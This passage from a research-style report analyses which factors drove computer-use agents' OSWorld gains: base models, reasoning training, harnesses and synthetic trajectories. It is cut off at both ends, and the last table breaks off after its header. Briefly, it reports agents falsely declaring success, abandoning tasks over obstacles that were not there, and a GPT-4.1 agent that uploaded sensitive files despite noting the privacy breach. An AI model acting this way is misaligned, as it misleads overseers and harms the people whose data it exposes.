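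The problem grows when the model that generates the trajectories is much stronger than the one that learns from them. Suppose a small model gains 20 points by imitating a leading commercial agent. Its developers would correctly report a gain from synthetic trajectories. But the commercial agent's skill may come from a better base model or from reinforcement learning, and the small model's ablation would not show those causes. Developers could separate the effect of the stronger agent's skill from the effect of adding trajectories by training identical models on the same tasks, with equal numbers of trajectories from a weak and a strong agent.

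Outsiders often cannot tell how much of a model's ability came from other models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with safeguards against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic evidently considers such copying a real possibility, but the safeguards are not evidence of which rival models have gained from it, or by how much.

### Why closed models allow only ranges

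Dividing a gain exactly among its causes requires a score for every combination of them. For a closed model, only the developer could produce most of these scores, because outsiders have no access to versions with, say, the new base model but the old reinforcement learning. Even with every score, the shares would depend on the rule used to divide the gain, such as the Shapley value, and on the scale used to measure it.

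Developers also release several changes together. With Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic more than tripled the number of pixels the model can accept, changed how it divides text into tokens, and added a new reasoning setting. The model also reasons for longer at high settings. Anthropic did not publish how much each change contributed to computer-use performance. OpenAI updated its Codex harness alongside GPT-6 Astra, which scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a test of both models in both harnesses, outsiders cannot know whether the harness contributed to the higher score.

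Comparing scores from different testers adds another source of error. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 77.3% on OSWorld-Verified with the reference harness in Yang and colleagues' paper and 83.4% in Anthropic's own tests. This 6.1-point gap is larger than the native difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 in the Pointer example. Testers sometimes agree much more closely. Steel.dev lists partial completion scores for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0 of 55.7% from Anthropic and 54.8% from the test's creators. But developers' charts often combine scores from different testers. Anthropic, for instance, runs its own models five times at maximum effort and takes the scores of Gemini and GPT models from published results.

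Outsiders can vary the things around a closed model, such as its harness and step limit, and see how much a factor's contribution depends on the order in which the factors are changed. In the table below, each range spans a factor's two possible contributions, with the Shapley value in brackets. The last row uses the maintainers' results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (27.1% with 15 steps, 35.6% with 100) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (42.9% with 15 steps, 62.9% with 100).

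| Comparison | Total gain | Due to the model | Due to the other factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7, adding Pointer | 11.5 | 2.1–5.9 (4.0) | Harness: 5.6–9.4 (7.5) |
| The same, with Anthropic's rerun native scores | 5.1 | 2.1–4.3 (3.2) | Harness: 0.8–3.0 (1.9) |
| Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8, adding StateAct (OSWorld 2.0) | 18.6 | 12.3–15.8 (14.1) | Harness: 2.8–6.3 (4.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5, 15 to 100 steps | 35.8 | 15.8–27.3 (21.6) | Steps: 8.5–20.0 (14.2) |

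The last row is the most reliable for OSWorld because all four scores come from the same testers on the repaired test. The newer model accounts for between 44% and 76% of the rise in that row. The range is wide because extra steps added 20.0 points to the newer model's score but only 8.5 to the older model's.

"The model" in this table still combines the base model, reasoning training, trajectories and reinforcement learning. Open models are the best available guide to how the gain splits among these. Training for computer use supplied 15.5 of EvoCUA-8B's 46.1 points and 15.7 of EvoCUA-32B's 56.7, or roughly 30% of each final score. The share could be quite different for closed models, whose developers may spend much more on reinforcement learning. Even for EvoCUA, 30% is probably too low if Alibaba had already trained the underlying Qwen3-VL models to operate screens.

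## How much came from stronger vision-language models?

EvoCUA-32B's base model could complete 41.0% of OSWorld's tasks before Meituan trained it for computer use. Every agent builds on its base model's abilities, so better base models could explain much of the rise in scores. But their effect is hard to separate from that of computer-use training, because companies now train their general models to operate screens too.

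### What a stronger base model brings

Finer vision is the easiest benefit to measure. A vision-language model turns an image into a limited number of tokens, so some models must shrink a screenshot before reading it. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained agents from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. The agent built on Qwen2-VL accepted at most 829,440 pixels, which is 40% of a 1920 × 1080 screenshot. The agents built on its successor, Qwen2.5-VL, accepted more than 12 million pixels, so they could read the screenshot without shrinking it.

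*CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much screenshot resolution matters. On a copy of OSWorld's desktop, Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, scored 27.1% with 1920 × 1080 screenshots and 22.6% with 1280 × 720 ones. After the model learned from GPT-5.5's trajectories, the gap grew to 7.9 points.

Later models also process images differently. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a design that feeds visual features from three depths of the vision component into the first three layers of the language model. This preserves fine detail that a single summary of the image could lose. Qwen3-VL also gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1000, so the centre of the screen is (500, 500) at any resolution.

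Longer memory lets an agent look back at more of its earlier screenshots. OpenCUA's agents keep three. *Qwen-CUA* describes an agent that keeps up to twenty. Beyond that limit, the harness replaces the ten oldest with a short text placeholder. On OSWorld the benefit seems modest, probably because the median task needs only six actions. Qwen3.5-4B, again after learning from GPT-5.5, scored 36.9% with one screenshot and 40.2% with four. Memory should matter more on OSWorld 2.0, where Qwen-CUA takes an average of 219 turns per task.

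The effect of software knowledge is harder to isolate. A model can learn where a menu is, or what a spreadsheet formula does, from manuals, forum posts and code that don't involve operating a screen. Wang and colleagues found that mixing general text into their agent's training raised its OSWorld score slightly. This is weak evidence that software knowledge helped, since the text may also have helped the agent follow instructions.

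### Scores on grounding tests

In a grounding test, the model receives one screenshot and an instruction and must give the position of the right button, cell or icon, so the test doesn't measure planning. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 items from professional software on high-resolution screens, where targets can be tiny. OSWorld-G has 564 items from the same kind of Ubuntu desktop as OSWorld.

The table lists scores for the Qwen family at two sizes. The Qwen2-VL score comes from *UI-E2I-Synth* (2025), the Qwen2.5-VL scores from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from Zhou and colleagues, who ran the models without reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also left out 54 impossible OSWorld-G items, which raises their scores on that benchmark by about a tenth.

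| Generation | ScreenSpot-Pro, 7–9 billion parameters | OSWorld-G, 7–9 billion | ScreenSpot-Pro, 27–32 billion | OSWorld-G, 27–32 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL | 1.6% | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 27.6% | 31.4% | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 55.2% | 64.3% | 57.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 58.1% | 68.2% | 69.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3.8 | – | – | 75.4% | 79.6% |

The early complaint that models could not click in the right place was well founded. Qwen2-VL could hardly find anything on a dense professional screen. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) presents accurate pointing as a main feature of the next generation. By 2026 the best commercial models had largely solved tests of this skill, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 93.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 92.5% on OSWorld-G.

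But a model can be good at grounding and still complete few tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-32B slightly outscores OpenCUA's Qwen2-VL agent on OSWorld-G (46.5% against 45.7%) and clearly beats it on ScreenSpot-Pro (39.4% against 23.7%). On OSWorld, however, it completes only 3.9% of the tasks, while the OpenCUA agent, a smaller model that had learned from recorded trajectories how to complete a task, manages 23.0%. The strongest models also rank differently on grounding and on full tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 5 is almost nine points behind GPT-6 Astra on ScreenSpot-Pro but 3.6 points ahead on OSWorld.

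A model's OSWorld score can climb steeply while the model improves only gradually at reading and clicking, because small improvements in single steps compound over a whole task. Wang and colleagues also compared models' individual actions with correct ones from recorded tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose an acceptable action 67.0% of the time and OpenCUA-32B 79.1%. If a task took six steps and any error caused failure, the models would complete about 9% and 24% of tasks, respectively. This is only an illustration, because real agents can recover from some errors and OpenCUA-32B had trained on similar recordings.

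### One family without outside training

Alibaba's general models improved greatly without any further training by agent developers. With 100 steps, Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed 5.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks in early results listed by Wang and colleagues, although Xue and colleagues list it at 8.8%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B, from late 2025, completed 38.1%. Qwen3.7, from 2026, completed 73.3% in tests by Qwen-CUA's developers. The gain from 5.0% is 68 points, nearly as large as the 74-point gap between the best agent of April 2024 (12.2%) and Claude Fable 5 (86.0%).

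A new general model could beat a specialist built on its predecessor. OpenCUA-32B was Qwen2.5-VL-32B trained on nearly 100 billion more tokens, and it scored 34.8%. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, released a few months later, scored 41.0% without further training.

General models had become good at short desktop tasks but could rarely finish workflows that take a person an hour or more. Qwen3.7 fully completes only 2.5% of the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0, compared with 18.5% for Qwen-CUA, which received far more training for computer use.

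### The same training on different base models

OpenCUA trained two base models in nearly the same way, so its results suggest how much the base model matters. Its Qwen2-VL agent scored 23.0% in the main comparison and about 20% in repeated 50-step runs. Its Qwen2.5-VL agent of the same size scored 28.1% with 50 steps. The newer base model appears to have added five to eight points.

But the two models were trained differently. The newer one learned from 41,428 trajectories with a training budget of about 200 billion tokens, and the older one from 27,804 trajectories with about 30 billion. The older model also saw shrunken screenshots. A similar loss of resolution lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 4.5 to 7.9 points when it used reasoning, so the lower resolution alone might account for the whole gap. Low resolution is a weakness of the older set-up, but a much narrower one than a general lack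 of visual understanding or knowledge.

EvoCUA's results are easier to interpret because Xue and colleagues used one method on several models. The method added almost the same number of points to the smaller and larger models, so the larger agent's final lead (56.7% against 46.1%) was already there in the base models.

The same team also continued training OpenCUA-72B, which is built on the older Qwen2.5-VL. It gained 10.7 points, and Qwen3-VL-32B gained 10.9 from the same stages, not counting the gain from its added actions. The OpenCUA-72B version finished at about 56%, and EvoCUA-32B, the Qwen3-VL-32B version, finished at 56.7%. So an older general model that another team had trained heavily for computer use ended up almost level with a newer one that had much less of that training, although the older model was more than twice as large.

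The base model's measured contribution also depends on who runs the test. Xue and colleagues found that EvoCUA-8B scored 15.5 points higher than its base model. In Zhou and colleagues' main runs, EvoCUA-8B scored 35.6%, which was 7.5 points above the base model without reasoning and 3.2 points above the base model with reasoning. Zhou and colleagues left out 29 impossible tasks, which may explain part of the difference, since Xue and colleagues had specifically trained EvoCUA to recognise such tasks and stop.

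### Size and generation

Newer models are often larger, so the effects of size and generation are easy to confuse. Zhou and colleagues tested models of several sizes from three generations on the same 332 OSWorld tasks. The table gives each model's better score, with or without reasoning, because the best setting differs between generations.

| Generation | 4 billion parameters | 8–9 billion | 27–32 billion |
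| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL | 29.8% | 32.4% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 29.6% | 38.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.8 | – | – | 59.2% |

Within Qwen3-VL, increasing the model's size from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters adds about 12 points. Moving from Qwen3-VL to Qwen3.8 adds nearly 18 points, even though the newer model is slightly smaller. At 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 scores no higher than Qwen3-VL, which suggests that very small models may not have the capacity to learn everything in the newer training. Differences of a few points are unreliable, because Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning scored 34.2% in another set of runs on the same tasks, six points more than in the main runs.

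The total number of parameters can also mislead. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-VL-235B uses 22 billion at a time, and on OSWorld it scores less than the 32-billion model, which uses all of its parameters. The scores that the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives for the reasoning versions follow the number in use:

| Total parameters | Parameters used per token | OSWorld score |
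| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion | 2 billion | 19.0% |
| 30 billion | 3 billion | 30.6% |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 31.4% |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 33.9% |
| 235 billion | 22 billion | 38.1% |
| 32 billion | 32 billion | 41.0% |

Among the largest models, extra size has added little on OSWorld. Qwen-CUA has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion at a time. Qwen-CUA-Max, trained with the same recipe, has more than a trillion parameters and scored 87.6%, compared with 86.2% for Qwen-CUA, a difference of about five tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, binary completion rose from 18.5% to 21.2%, or about three tasks, while partial completion rose more clearly, from 48.4% to 53.3%. Scores on the original OSWorld are already near the maximum, which hides some of the benefit of size, and faulty tasks may make up much of what remains unsolved.

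Much smaller models also get close to these scores. Holo3, a computer-use model from the French company H Company, has 35 billion parameters and scores 80.4%. Yutori reports 85.3% for its Navigator n2, which has 27 billion. That is 2.3 points below Qwen-CUA-Max, which has more than 30 times as many parameters. The general model Qwen3.8 is the same size as Navigator n2 but scores 59.2% in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The testers and task sets differ, but a 26-point gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. A high score on OSWorld no longer requires a very large model, though size may still matter for things these scores don't cover, such as long workflows and unfamiliar software.

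### Computer-use training inside general models

The Qwen results are not strong evidence for the effect of better vision and knowledge, because Alibaba also trained the model for computer use. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes training data from desktop, mobile and web interfaces. Some of it taught the model to describe the elements of a screen and give their positions. The data also included multi-step task trajectories, which Alibaba generated with a system that improved as it ran. People checked some of these trajectories, and the developers added written reasoning to teach the model to plan and correct its mistakes.

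This training began before the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. A pre-training phase of about a trillion tokens included more examples of agents following instructions than the phase before it. A later set of worked reasoning examples emphasized agent tasks, and the reinforcement learning included grounding. So another team that fine-tunes Qwen3-VL on trajectories is adding to skills Alibaba already trained with some of the same methods.

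*UI-E2I-Synth* notes that the pre-training of the earlier Qwen2-VL also included screenshots of software, but screenshots prepare a model for OSWorld much less directly than complete attempts at tasks do. The rise from 5.0% to 38.1% combines better vision, wider knowledge and training for the kind of work that OSWorld measures. The report on Qwen3-VL does not separate the effect of that training from the rest, for example by testing a version trained without computer-use data.

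### Main cause or carrier of earlier training?

The base model can be seen as the main cause, because replacing an old general model with a new one gives most of the historical gain with no further work. But that gain can also be attributed mainly to computer-use training, since developers moved much of that training into models that they sold or released as general ones.

OpenCUA-72B is the best evidence for the second reading. Wang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score from 5.0% to 45.0% by further training. That is higher than either Qwen3-VL-32B or Qwen3-VL-235B scored on release. The 40-point gain therefore did not require a new generation of base model, though it did require some help from other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning in the training data, and o3 produced some of the trajectories with a separate grounding model.

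There is also good evidence that newer base models learn more easily. OpenCUA-72B needed about 266 billion tokens of training to reach 45.0%. Qwen3.5-4B, with about one eighteenth as many parameters, reached 44.8% on the copy of OSWorld after training on only 5,000 successful trajectories from GPT-5.5. Some of this was due to the quality of the trajectories, since the small model reached only 35.4% when Qwen3.5-27B supplied them instead. Qwen3.5-4B could also complete over a fifth of the tasks before this training, so it had probably already been trained on computer use.

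The older Qwen2.5-VL generation reached about 56% after both OpenCUA's and EvoCUA's training, while the best agents on newer models score between 86% and 88%. This difference of about 30 points is a rough upper limit on what better vision and knowledge contributed by themselves, because training for computer use also improved in the meantime. Qwen-CUA's developers, for example, built about 40,000 verifiable tasks and ran tens of thousands of simulated computers at once. The share due to better vision and knowledge is therefore probably well below 30 points, though the resolution experiments suggest that it is more than a few.

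So the carrier reading better fits the rise to about 45%. Above that, the evidence is not enough to tell the two readings apart, because every high-scoring agent has both a newer base model and much more training for computer use. The distinction hardly matters to a company choosing a model, which gets both together, but it matters a great deal for forecasting. A laboratory that improved only general vision and knowledge should not expect another jump like the one from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL.

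## What did training models to reason add?

Alibaba released its Qwen3-VL models in "Thinking" versions, trained to reason at length before answering, and "Instruct" versions, which answer without long reasoning. The two largest Thinking models scored 6.5 and 8.4 points higher on OSWorld than their Instruct versions, so part of the gain from one Qwen generation to the next came with reasoning training.

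### What reasoning does within a step

The simplest agent maps a screenshot directly to an action, such as a click at a certain point. A reasoning agent writes out its thinking before giving the action. *ScaleCUA* (2025) describes models that can work either way, though reasoning first takes more time and compute because the model generates more text.

One of OpenCUA's example tasks is to insert a table with 5 rows and 2 columns on the slide called "Features". Suppose the agent has opened the table dialog, which shows 2 rows and 5 columns. A direct agent may press OK, because people usually do that soon after opening such a dialog. A reasoning agent can first record its progress by writing that the right slide is open and the dialog has appeared. It can then write that the two numbers are swapped and must be corrected before it presses OK. Because a model's next output depends on the text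 it has just written, the agent is now much more likely to click on the field for rows.

An agent can also use its reasoning to record information that is about to leave the screen. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) adds such notes to its training trajectories, for example of prices that the agent will need later. However, Wang and colleagues found that keeping the full reasoning from earlier steps did not help OpenCUA, so it keeps a short description of each past action instead.

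Much of the benefit may come from recovering after mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary models on general tests. On problems that needed step-by-step computation, the reasoning models recovered from detected errors two to three times as often as the ordinary ones. Without detected errors, both kinds of model were right 96–99% of the time.

### Adding reasoning to recorded actions

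Recordings of people using computers contain clicks and keystrokes but not the reasoning behind them. OpenCUA used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to add that reasoning in two passes. In the first, Claude compared the screenshots before and after each action to judge whether the action was correct. In the second, it wrote the reasoning for each correct action, using the task, the history and the comments from the first pass. OpenCUA did not train its models on the incorrect actions, but the reasoning for later steps could mention a mistake and explain how to fix it.

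An agent trained on about 27,000 trajectories without reasoning completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. OpenCUA's Qwen2-VL agent, trained on a similar number of trajectories with reasoning, completed 18.5% with a 15-step limit. Reasoning probably accounts for less than the full 14-point difference, because the second agent's training also used a different screenshot history and mix of data.

In a narrower ablation, replacing short written reasoning with longer reasoning that checked for errors raised the score from 11.5% to 15.3%. Mixing training formats also helped. An agent trained only on reasoning followed by an action scored 13.1%, while one also trained on bare action descriptions and longer screen descriptions scored 18.5%.

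Writing out reasoning during the test mattered less than training on it. The same trained agent scored 16.9% when it wrote only a short description of each action and 18.5% when it reasoned first. It scored 17.6% when it both described the screen and reasoned, perhaps because the description included irrelevant details. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Training on reasoning may have taught the agent which actions suit which screens, which would help even when it wrote no reasoning during the test.

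### CoT-Factory

Leading commercial models often hide their reasoning, so their trajectories have the same gap as human recordings. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoT-Factory*, trained a model specifically to fill it. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a common name for written reasoning.)

An open model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, first proposed its own reasoning and next action at 70,724 points in recorded trajectories. A small model learned from these examples to infer the reasoning behind an action, given the action and the history before it. It then wrote reasoning for recorded actions that had none, without seeing what happened next. A third model checked the claims and plans in each piece of reasoning against the history, and the small model had up to eight attempts to pass this check.

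The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on the completed trajectories and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

| Training data | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None (the original model) | 18.4% |
| Actions with the reasoning removed | 3.3% |
| Actions with reasoning from Trace Inversion, an earlier method | 13.5% |
| Actions with reasoning from CoT-Factory | 27.0% |
| Actions with their original reasoning | 28.5% |

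On average across eight measures, the reconstructed reasoning recovered 68% of the gain from the original reasoning. The score on GAIA, a test of general assistants, fell by about two points because the agent sometimes failed to submit a final answer.

The quality of the reasoning matters, since training on reasoning from Trace Inversion left the model worse than no training. Zhu and colleagues also found that the reasoning that made a recorded action most predictable could contain arithmetic errors or misread the situation. On a subset of 50 tasks, checking individual claims and plans in the reasoning raised success from 31.3% to 37.3%, while asking a model for an overall verdict did not help.

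None of these tests uses a screen and mouse, so they are only indirect evidence about computer use. The drop to 3.3% resembles OpenCUA's poor result when trained on actions without reasoning. But Qwen3.5-4B could already reason, so training it on actions alone may have partly taught it to stop reasoning.

### Reasoning learned on other problems

Models can also learn to reason through reinforcement learning on problems that don't involve operating a computer but whose answers a program can check. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes about 30,000 such problems in mathematics, coding, logic, grounding and visual puzzles. Alibaba removed problems that an early model never solved in 16 attempts and problems that the model in training solved more than 90% of the time.

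Habits such as checking a result and trying another approach could carry over from mathematics and puzzles to software. There is some evidence of reasoning carrying over between kinds of problem. After Alibaba trained its smaller models on text-only answers from a stronger model, they also became better at reasoning about images. However, the Thinking models also learned from worked examples of agent tasks, so we can't tell from their OSWorld scores how much mathematics and puzzles alone contributed.

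### Thinking and Instruct versions compared

Alibaba published OSWorld scores for the Instruct and Thinking versions of six models. The last column is the Thinking version's score on ScreenSpot-Pro, the grounding test, minus the Instruct version's.

| Qwen3-VL model | Instruct, OSWorld | Thinking, OSWorld | Difference | Difference on ScreenSpot-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 235 billion (22 billion in use) | 31.6% | 38.1% | +6.5 | −0.2 |
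| 32 billion | 32.6% | 41.0% | +8.4 | −0.8 |
| 30 billion (3 billion in use) | 30.3% | 30.6% | +0.3 | −3.2 |
| 8 billion | 33.9% | 33.9% | 0.0 | −8.0 |
| 4 billion | 26.2% | 31.4% | +5.2 | −10.3 |
| 2 billion | 17.0% | 19.0% | +2.0 | −16.3 |

The average gain on OSWorld is 3.7 points. Wang and colleagues list the 38.1% score under a limit of 100 steps. The Instruct and Thinking scores come from the same tables, so they probably have the same step limit.

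*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two 8-billion-parameter versions with better controls. Both versions used the same harness and a 50-step limit, and their scores were averaged over five runs on 309 OSWorld tasks. The Thinking version scored 30.5% and the Instruct version 25.4%, a gap of 5.1 points, whereas Alibaba found no gap. Zhou and colleagues found a gap of 4.3 points in their main runs, but the Instruct version was slightly ahead in another set of runs. For this model, the benefit of training to reason is probably between zero and five points.

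The gain was also uneven across tasks. In Fan and colleagues' runs, the Thinking version scored much higher on text documents (51.3% against 29.9%) and slides (28.5% against 18.5%), but only slightly higher on tasks that use several applications (8.3% against 7.0%), where planning should matter most.

When the researchers added tools that the agents could call instead of clicking, the Thinking version's score rose to 34.5% and the Instruct version's fell to 19.5%, widening the gap to 15 points. With tools, the Instruct version sometimes called ones that did not exist, and it wrongly declared success on 33.0% of tasks, compared with 21.7% for the Thinking version. Fan and colleagues do not conclude that written reasoning caused the difference, because the two versions also differ in other ways.

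*Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?* (Zhang, Gao and Xu, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on and off on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks. Reasoning raised its score by 4.3 to 9.5 points in all three harnesses, but made almost no difference on the hardest tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash's reasoning version scored 2.5 to 3.5 points lower than the ordinary one. It failed 12% of tasks that the ordinary version completed, but the net loss was small because it also completed tasks that the ordinary version failed.

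A model can also do well without long reasoning. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists Claude Opus 4.1 at 44.4% on OSWorld with extended thinking off, higher than any Qwen3-VL model scored with reasoning.

### Why o3 scored only 23.0%

OpenAI's o3 was one of the strongest reasoning models of 2025, but its native score in July of that year was only 23.0% with a limit of 100 steps. On Yutori's list, OpenCUA-7B scored 26.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4% at the same limit. OpenCUA-7B is a small model and much weaker than o3 at mathematics, but its developers had trained it to operate screens.

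Grounding was probably the main thing o3 lacked, since it reached 51.0% when a separate 7-billion-parameter model chose where to click. An agent can reason its way to the right button and still miss it when it clicks. If a task takes six actions, each needing a correct decision and an accurate click, then raising the share of correct decisions from 80% to 95% increases the success rate of an agent with 95% click accuracy from 19% to 54%. With 60% click accuracy, the success rate rises only from about 1% to 3%. Reasoning improves success by the same factor in both cases, but the second agent gains only about two percentage points because its success rate starts so low.

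OpenAI's o3 scored 9.1% with 15 steps, 17.2% with 50 and 23.0% with 100, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing beyond 50. Retrying missed clicks may explain why o3 kept improving with more steps.

### When reasoning makes an agent worse

Reasoning can make clicks less accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on phone screenshots, models had to give the centre of the target, and accuracy fell from 53.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 23.3% for its reasoning version. Reasoning improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy by 8.6 points in the same format but reduced it in another. *UI-AGILE* (2025) found that models trained to act without reasoning were slightly better at grounding but much worse at choosing actions. The pattern may extend beyond screens. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) found that, in simulated physical environments, reasoning helped models plan but hurt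 them on tasks that needed precise movement.

*TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive visual puzzles and found that those that wrote more reasoning tended to succeed less often. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, averaged 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 averaged 24,015 and solved 32.0% of the puzzles. Weaker models may write more because they are stuck, so this does not show that long reasoning caused the failures. The stronger models wrote much more reasoning on hard puzzles than on easy ones, while the weaker ones wrote almost the same amount on both.

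Reasoning can also lead a model into mistakes. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a text-based agent that concluded from its reasoning that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without trying to open it. In other cases, the agent decided it could do a calculation without its code tool and gave a confident wrong answer, although it used the tool correctly when it did not reason first.

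Even correct reasoning does not guarantee the right action. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), a computer-use agent built on GPT-4.1 wrote that uploading sensitive files to a public folder would violate privacy, and then uploaded them.

### How much reasoning training adds

Training models to reason at length probably adds between zero and eight points on OSWorld if they can already operate a screen. Eight points would be about a ninth of the 74-point rise since April 2024. Reasoning may add as much as 14 points compared with training on actions alone, but that figure comes from one small model and includes the effects of other changes.

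The gain from training models to reason depends on accurate grounding and on training examples whose reasoning is correct and leads to the recorded action. The gain could be larger for the best closed models, but few matched comparisons exist for them. In *CUA-Skill* (2026), GPT-5 scored 17 points higher on a Windows test with low reasoning than with minimal reasoning, but this difference shows how much one finished model relies on reasoning during a task, not how much reasoning training improved it.

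## How do scores grow with more recorded and synthetic trajectories?

An agent learns its actions and much of its reasoning from trajectories, and developers have found faster ways to produce them. OpenCUA's 32-billion-parameter agent learned from 41,428 human recordings in 2025. By November 2026, *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had fine-tuned a slightly smaller agent on about 115,000 tasks that models had found in videos or generated. More data raised scores in every project that varied the amount, but the strength of the models that helped make the data seems to matter at least as much as the quantity.

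### Recording people

OpenCUA's dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks that people carried out on their own computers: about 12,000 on Windows and about 5,000 each on macOS and Ubuntu. A background program recorded the screen, every mouse and keyboard event, and the accessibility tree. Wang and colleagues let the annotators choose tasks from about 200 applications and websites. They asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five. The average task has 18.6 steps.

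A raw recording can contain thousands of tiny events, so software merges them into actions such as typing a sentence or dragging a file. It then pairs each action with a screenshot. For a click, it uses the last distinct frame before the mouse starts to move, because in a later frame the pointer might already be on the button, and the model could learn to click wherever the pointer is.

Annotators completed about ten tasks an hour, and the dataset took six months and cost about $32,000. A larger dataset would need more people or more time. The annotators also didn't always know the most efficient method, such as a keyboard shortcut or a short script.

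### Tutorials, videos and exploration

One alternative is to use material that people have already published. AgentTrek has an agent follow written web tutorials and records what it does. Wang and colleagues list 10,398 AgentTrek trajectories, all on websites, averaging 12.1 steps.

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extracted trajectories from YouTube tutorials, which show actions without listing them. A filter kept only the parts of each video with a visible mouse pointer. One model then detected when the user clicked, typed or scrolled, and another identified where the click landed or what the user typed. Both models were trained on OpenCUA's recordings, which contain the video and the true actions. GPT-5 then wrote the reasoning for each step, using the frames before and after it and the narrator's words.

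VideoAgentTrek turned 39,000 videos into 1.52 million computer-use steps. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4.5% on OSWorld without further training, 9.3% after training on human demonstrations, and 15.8% when it trained on the videos before the demonstrations. The video data probably accounts for less than the 6.5-point difference, because the 15.8% also appears to include a gain from extra test-time compute.

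In OS-Genesis, an agent first explores a program without a goal, and a model then names a task that the agent's actions would complete. For example, if the agent opened the settings and switched on dark mode, the task could be "Turn on dark mode." *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists GPT-4o as the model used for this data. The method avoids impossible tasks, but undirected exploration probably rarely produces long, purposeful work. OS-Genesis trajectories average only 6.4 steps.

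### How EvoCUA generates tasks

A video doesn't come with a program that can check whether an agent has repeated the work correctly. EvoCUA's developers therefore generated tasks and checkers together. Xue and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. The developers divide the work in each application into small skills, such as sorting data or making a chart. They combine these with imagined users, such as a teacher preparing slides.
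2. Scripts create starting files with varied names, prices and dates. The developers add images, audio and slides from the internet so that the files are as messy as real ones.
3. A vision-language model writes the instruction, the correct result and a program that checks for it.
4. The system runs this program on a simulated computer and returns any errors to the model. The model revises its work until the program runs and passes quality checks.
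5. An existing agent attempts the task. The checker and a separate reward model both grade the attempts, and people inspect a sample of the tasks on which the two grades differ widely.
6. Filters remove tasks that match existing tests too closely in their instructions, starting settings, checkers or answer files.

The result was tens of thousands of verifiable tasks. The agent in training attempts the harder ones more times. It stops once its success rate on a task reaches a set threshold, which falls as the number of attempts rises. For example, it might stop after four attempts if three succeeded, but otherwise continue to 16, of which only a third would need to succeed.

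Even successful attempts used for rejection fine-tuning can contain wasted actions, so a judge model marks redundant steps and the agent does not learn from them. For impossible tasks, the developers keep only the agent's final reasoning and its report that the task cannot be done.

### Separate checkers and recombined tasks

A model that writes both the solution and the checker can make the checker too narrow. Suppose the task is to export a report as a PDF. The model might write a checker that accepts only the file name used in its own solution, even though the instruction allows any name.

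*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) divides the work between two agents. One builds the starting state and the correct final state on two virtual machines. The other writes the checker using the instruction and both machines, without seeing the scripts that set them up. The agents repeat this until the checker can tell the two states apart. Several model judgements then filter out unclear or easily exploited tasks, and a strong agent attempts the rest to confirm they can be solved.

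CUA-Gym contains 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, of which 16 are desktop applications and 94 are imitation websites. A developer can load an imitation site with any data and reset it afterwards, so the same mail site can start with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another.

CUA-Master starts from tutorial videos for more than 650 applications. A model breaks each demonstration into reusable operations and combines them into new tasks. The developers can make a task harder by requiring more operations or applications. If an attempt fails, a model finds the step where it went wrong. The system restores the computer to an earlier state, and the agent tries again with a hint about the error.

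On tasks with 40 operations across three applications, 49.8% of attempts succeeded this way, compared with 14.6% of attempts that restarted from the beginning. A task without a successful attempt contributes nothing to supervised fine-tuning, so without such retries the training data would contain far fewer long tasks.

Two other projects are both named ScaleCUA. The 2025 *ScaleCUA* combined data from automated agents and human experts on six platforms. The July 2026 *ScaleCUA* ran more than 100 agents at once to generate over 24,000 verifiable tasks, and its agent reached 68.7% on OSWorld.

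### Scores and amounts of data

The studies that varied the amount of data used different models, training methods and units, so their results do not form a single curve.

| Project | Model before training | Amount of data | OSWorld result |
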